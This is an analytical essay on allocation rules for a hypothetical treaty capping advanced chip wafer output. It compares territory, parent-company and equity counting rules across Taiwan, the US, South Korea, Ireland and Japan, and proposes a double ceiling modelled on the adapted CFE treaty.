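| About 2028 (thousand wafers a month) | Territory rule | Parent rule | Equity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 420 (60.0%) | 500 (71.4%) | 497.3 (71.0%) |
| United States | 170 (24.3%) | 90 (12.9%) | 90 (12.9%) |
| South Korea | 60 (8.6%) | 110 (15.7%) | 110 (15.7%) |
| Ireland | 30 (4.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 20 (2.9%) | 0 | 2.7 (0.4%) |
| Total | 700 | 700 | 700 |

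Foreign-owned plants now make 160,000 wafers, or 23% of the total. The gap between Taiwan's share by territory and its share by parent has grown from 4 percentage points to more than 11, and the United States has almost twice as many wafers by territory as by parent. Between 2026 and 2028, South Korea's share falls by territory but rises by parent, because all of Samsung's assumed growth is in Texas.

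Because the table counts Intel's fabs as wholly American, Kumamoto is the only plant listed where the equity and parent rules give different results. Under the 2024 ownership plan, TSMC holds 86.5% of the venture, and Sony, Denso and Toyota together hold 13.5%. The equity rule therefore credits Japan with 2,700 of the plant's 20,000 wafers a month and Taiwan with the other 17,300. The territory rule would credit Japan with all 20,000, and the parent rule with none. At Fab 52 alone, counting Brookfield's 49% stake would move 19,600 of the 40,000 wafers assumed for 2028 from the American total to Canada's.

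### How far to trust the gap

Published forecasts are similar. SemiMedia reports that TrendForce expects Taiwan to have about 55% of the world's advanced capacity in 2030, counted by territory, compared with 60% here for 2028. In March 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected the United States to reach 22% by 2030. The 24% in the table is for 2028, but it includes unfinished fabs at full capacity and excludes China.

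The Taiwanese economy ministry's forecast for 2030, which TrendForce also reported, puts 85% of production below 5nm in Taiwan and 15% in the United States. Those shares leave nothing for Samsung's fabs in South Korea, so the ministry was presumably counting only TSMC. Counting only TSMC in the 2028 table gives Taiwan a similar share, with 360,000 of 420,000 wafers at 3nm and 2nm, or 86%.

The weakest number is probably TSMC's 2nm capacity. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive expects annual capacity for the 2nm family to more than double in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with 정's estimate of only 110,000 wafers a month by mid-2027. If Taiwan had another 80,000 wafers in 2028, the difference between its two shares would shrink from 11.4 points to 10.3. If Taylor made 20,000 wafers instead of 50,000,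 the foreign-owned share of the total would be 19% instead of 23%. Neither change would reduce the gap to its small 2026 size.

The gap between Taiwan's two shares widens faster when wafers are weighted by computing power. This again assumes that each generation gives 1.5 times as much computing power per wafer as the one before. In 2026 Arizona makes the oldest wafers in the count, so the gap is only 2.6 points. By 2028 Arizona is also making 3nm and 2nm wafers, and the gap is about 10 points.

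After 2028 the gap could grow further. TSMC plans to eventually make at least 100,000 wafers a month in Arizona, though Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* gives no date. 서 reports in *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'* that Samsung's second Taylor fab, due in 2030, will be about one and a half times as large as the first. But TSMC's home capacity is growing too, with 13 plants under way in Taiwan, including packaging plants, compared with five or six abroad.

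### Who would want which rule

President Trump's forecast of a 50% American chip share, which CNA reported in July, is based on counting by territory. This suits him because he wants to show that manufacturing is returning, but under a cap, the same count would use up the American allowance.

Suppose a treaty caps output at 600,000 wafers a month, a fifth more than in 2026, and gives each country its 2026 share. Each country's allowance is then 1.2 times its 2026 total, counted under whichever rule the treaty uses.

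| Country (thousand wafers a month) | Territory rule: allowance | Planned for 2028 | Difference | Parent rule: allowance | Planned for 2028 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 444 | 420 | 24 under | 468 | 500 | 32 over |
| United States | 60 | 170 | 110 over | 60 | 90 | 30 over |
| South Korea | 72 | 60 | 12 under | 72 | 110 | 38 over |
| Ireland | 24 | 30 | 6 over | 0 | 0 | None |
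| Japan | 0 | 20 | 20 over | 0 | 0 | None |

The plans exceed the cap by 100,000 wafers, so some planned output has to be cut. Under the territory rule, the United States would have to leave almost two-thirds of its planned capacity idle, while Taiwan and South Korea could run all their planned domestic capacity. Under the parent rule, TSMC would have to cut its worldwide output by about 6%, and Intel and Samsung would have to cut theirs by about a third.

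The United States would therefore prefer the parent rule. So would Japan and Ireland, because their planned fabs would use up other countries' allowances under it. Taiwan and South Korea would prefer the territory rule. Without Brookfield's stake, the equity rule gives almost the same result as the parent rule, except that Japan, which starts with no allowance, would be 2,700 wafers over.

These preferences depend on how negotiators set the allowances. If they used shares of planned capacity in 2028 instead, the American allowance under the territory rule would rise from 60,000 wafers to about 146,000. Changing the base year would benefit the United States slightly more than changing the rule. Governments that expected a treaty would also have a strong reason to speed up fab construction. The Montreal Protocol partly avoided this problem by using figures for 1986, the year before governments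 signed it.

Shares based on demand would be worse for Taiwan than any counting rule. Taiwan has 23% of the world's foundry capacity but 4% of wafer demand, according to estimates by the research firm Yole Group in Evertiq's *Semiconductor foundry landscape to transform by 2030* (2025). Those figures include older nodes, but 4% of a 600,000-wafer cap would be 24,000 wafers, or about one fab's output.

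### Two limits on every tank

Governments once agreed to limit both the weapons each state owned and the weapons on its territory. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, set equal limits for the two groups on tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. By 1999 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and three of its former members had joined NATO, so limits by group no longer made sense. That November, thirty states signed an adapted treaty in Istanbul with separate limits for each country.

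The adapted treaty had two kinds of ceiling. A national ceiling limited the weapons that a state's own forces held anywhere in the treaty area. A territorial ceiling limited the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on a state's territory, including those of foreign forces. Germany's national ceiling for tanks was 3,444, and its territorial ceiling was 4,704. If Germany kept its full national allowance of tanks at home, its allies could station another 1,260 there.

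An American tank in Germany counted once toward the American national ceiling and once toward the German territorial ceiling. Counting it twice caused no problem because each count had its own limit. The treaty also let states exceed a territorial ceiling for temporary deployments, normally by up to 153 tanks.

The adapted treaty never entered into force, because all thirty signatories had to ratify it and most did not. Russia had promised at the Istanbul summit to withdraw its forces from Moldova, close some of its bases in Georgia and negotiate over the rest. NATO's members refused to ratify until Russia had kept those promises. Russia replied that the promises were not part of the treaty, and ratified in 2004. It suspended the 1990 treaty in December 2007 and left it in November 2023, after which the NATO members suspended it.

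The dispute was about foreign troops whose hosts wanted them to leave, whereas no government is asking TSMC to leave. The two ceilings did not cause the failure, but no one learned how well they would have worked.

### The double ceiling for fabs

A double ceiling on chips would set one limit on the wafers made on a state's territory and another on the wafers its companies make anywhere. Every wafer would count toward both the host state's territorial limit and the company limit of the parent's home state. The allowances in the last table can serve as both sets of ceilings.

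The ownership limit is the one that constrains Taiwan and South Korea. Both have room for more production at home, but TSMC's planned output is 32,000 wafers over its limit and Samsung's is 38,000 over. The United States' plans exceed both limits, but the territorial limit is much tighter. Only the territorial limit affects Ireland and Japan, since none of the companies in the count is Irish or Japanese.

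The two limits together would also keep world output below the agreed total. Taiwan's planned fabs can make 420,000 wafers and South Korea's 60,000, while the territorial ceilings restrict the United States to 60,000, Ireland to 24,000 and Japan to none. That adds up to 564,000 wafers, 36,000 fewer than the treaty allows.

TSMC and Samsung could make up the difference by producing more at home, 24,000 wafers in Taiwan and 12,000 in South Korea. But Samsung would then reach its ownership limit and have to leave Taylor idle. TSMC could make 24,000 wafers in Arizona, and Intel 36,000 in the United States and 24,000 in Ireland. Each of these figures is a fifth higher than in 2026. When both sets of ceilings add up to exactly the world cap, world output can reach the cap only if the pattern of foreign ownership stays as it was at the start.

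Germany's tank ceilings suggest a way to avoid this problem. If negotiators made one set of limits add up to the cap and made the other somewhat higher, companies would have room to build abroad. The tighter limits would control world output, and the looser ones would only stop production from becoming concentrated in one country or company. Japan would also need a territorial ceiling above zero, whatever its output in the base year.

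### Three events that leave world output unchanged

A good rule shouldn't change much when nothing happens to the number of chips. The examples here start from the 2028 figures.

In the first case, TSMC closes a line that makes 20,000 wafers a month in Taiwan and moves the machines to Phoenix. In the second case, Intel sells the whole Leixlip fab, which makes 30,000 wafers a month, to a Japanese company. In the third case, TSMC moves its headquarters to the United States, and the treaty determines a company's nationality by the location of its headquarters.

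| Event | Territory rule | Parent rule | Equity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC moves a line to Phoenix | Taiwan loses 20,000; United States gains 20,000 | No change | No change |
| Intel sells Leixlip to a Japanese company | No change | United States loses 30,000; Japan gains 30,000 | United States loses 30,000; Japan gains 30,000 |
| TSMC moves its headquarters to the United States | No change | Taiwan loses 500,000; United States gains 500,000 | Taiwan loses 497,300; United States gains 497,300 |

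Under a double ceiling, the move to Phoenix would need room under the American territorial limit, and the other two events would need room under an ownership limit. If Japan had an ownership ceiling of zero, Intel could not sell the fab to a Japanese buyer unless the buyer shut it down.

The event that changes the territory count takes by far the longest. C.C. Wei told investors that a new foundry fab takes two or three years to build and another one or two to reach mass production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026), so governments would see such a move coming years ahead. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* estimates that a 2nm module for 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. Moving used machines saves part of the cost, but TSMC still needs a building for them.

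A sale can go through in months. If Intel sold only 49% of Leixlip, the count under the parent rule would stay the same, while the equity rule would move 14,700 wafers to the buyer's country. Such a stake may have little bearing on who runs the plant. Apollo's 49% of Fab 34 was mainly a way for Intel to raise money without weakening its balance sheet, according to Verdict's *Intel agrees $14.2bn buyback of chip fab JV stake in Ireland*. Intel's Arizona deal with Brookfield, a foreign investor, would also change two countries' totals under the equity rule.

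TSMC is very unlikely to leave Taiwan, but companies do change nationality. Broadcom, a chip designer that also owns a fab in Colorado, moved its legal home from Singapore to the United States in 2018. If nationality depended on place of incorporation, the fab would have counted as Singaporean in March and American by the end of April, even though its workers and machines were the same. A treaty could fix each company's nationality on the day of signing, or wait several years before recognizing a change, as CORSIA does for airlines. But the longer the delay, the less the count would reflect who owned the plants.

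### Arguments over the right count

The territory rule has the advantage of making each state answerable for wafers from the fabs that its own inspectors and courts can reach. Its totals are also the hardest to change through paperwork alone, as the three events show.

However, a host with too little allowance has to decide which companies get it. In the example, the US government would have 60,000 wafers to divide among fabs that could make 170,000. It would be tempted to give them all to Intel, in which it bought a stake of about a tenth in August 2025. TSMC and Samsung would then have spent tens of billions of dollars on idle fabs. The treaty could require the host to cut every company's output by the same proportion, which would leave TSMC and Intel with about 21,000 wafers each and Samsung with 18,000. That would be fair to the companies, but the US government might not accept it.

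Defenders of the parent rule can point to countries outside the treaty. According to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), Bloomberg News reported in May 2025 that TSMC was talking with White House officials about an advanced fab in the United Arab Emirates. Wei said the next month that the company had no plans to build in the Middle East. If the Emirates stayed outside the treaty, wafers from such a fab would count toward no country under the territorial rule, but toward Taiwan under the parent rule.

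Treaty members could also close this gap in the territory rule by agreeing to refuse Dutch lithography machines and Taiwan's approval to any country that had not joined. TSMC could not equip an advanced fab in the Emirates without both. According to Patel and colleagues, the talks reportedly collapsed because Washington wanted sovereign control over the site, even though a Taiwanese company would have owned the fab. The parent rule also has a gap, since a company from a country outside the treaty would escape it wherever it built, unless the host's allowance applied too.

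A second argument for the parent rule is that TSMC's know-how remains Taiwanese wherever its fabs are. About 87% of its employees work in Taiwan, and its Arizona operation still relies largely on engineers and suppliers in Asia, as Patel and colleagues report. On this view, the territory count for 2028 overstates American independence, because 60,000 of the 170,000 wafers would depend on help from Taiwan.

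The argument is a good one about dependence, but ownership is a poor measure of know-how. Observer reports that TSMC insists on operating any fab it shares with Musk's Terafab project, but that Wei told investors in October that the ownership could take different forms. If Musk's companies owned such a fab and TSMC ran it, the parent rule would count every wafer as American, even though the process and the managers came from Taiwan.

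The equity rule looks fairest to joint ventures, because companies that share a plant's cost and profit would also share its use of their countries' allowances. For Kumamoto, though, it moves only 2,700 of 700,000 wafers, and inspectors would have to keep a register of shareholders to apply it. It would move more wafers at Fab 52, but the partner there is an investment firm that does not make chips. It would also matter more under a cap that covered older nodes, since European companies are to own 30% of the Dresden fab.

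It is also hard to say where an equity count should stop, because if the nationalities of a fab's owners matter, the nationalities of those owners' shareholders may matter too. Foreigners hold most of TSMC's shares, so counting its output by shareholder nationality would take more than 250,000 wafers a month out of Taiwan's total.
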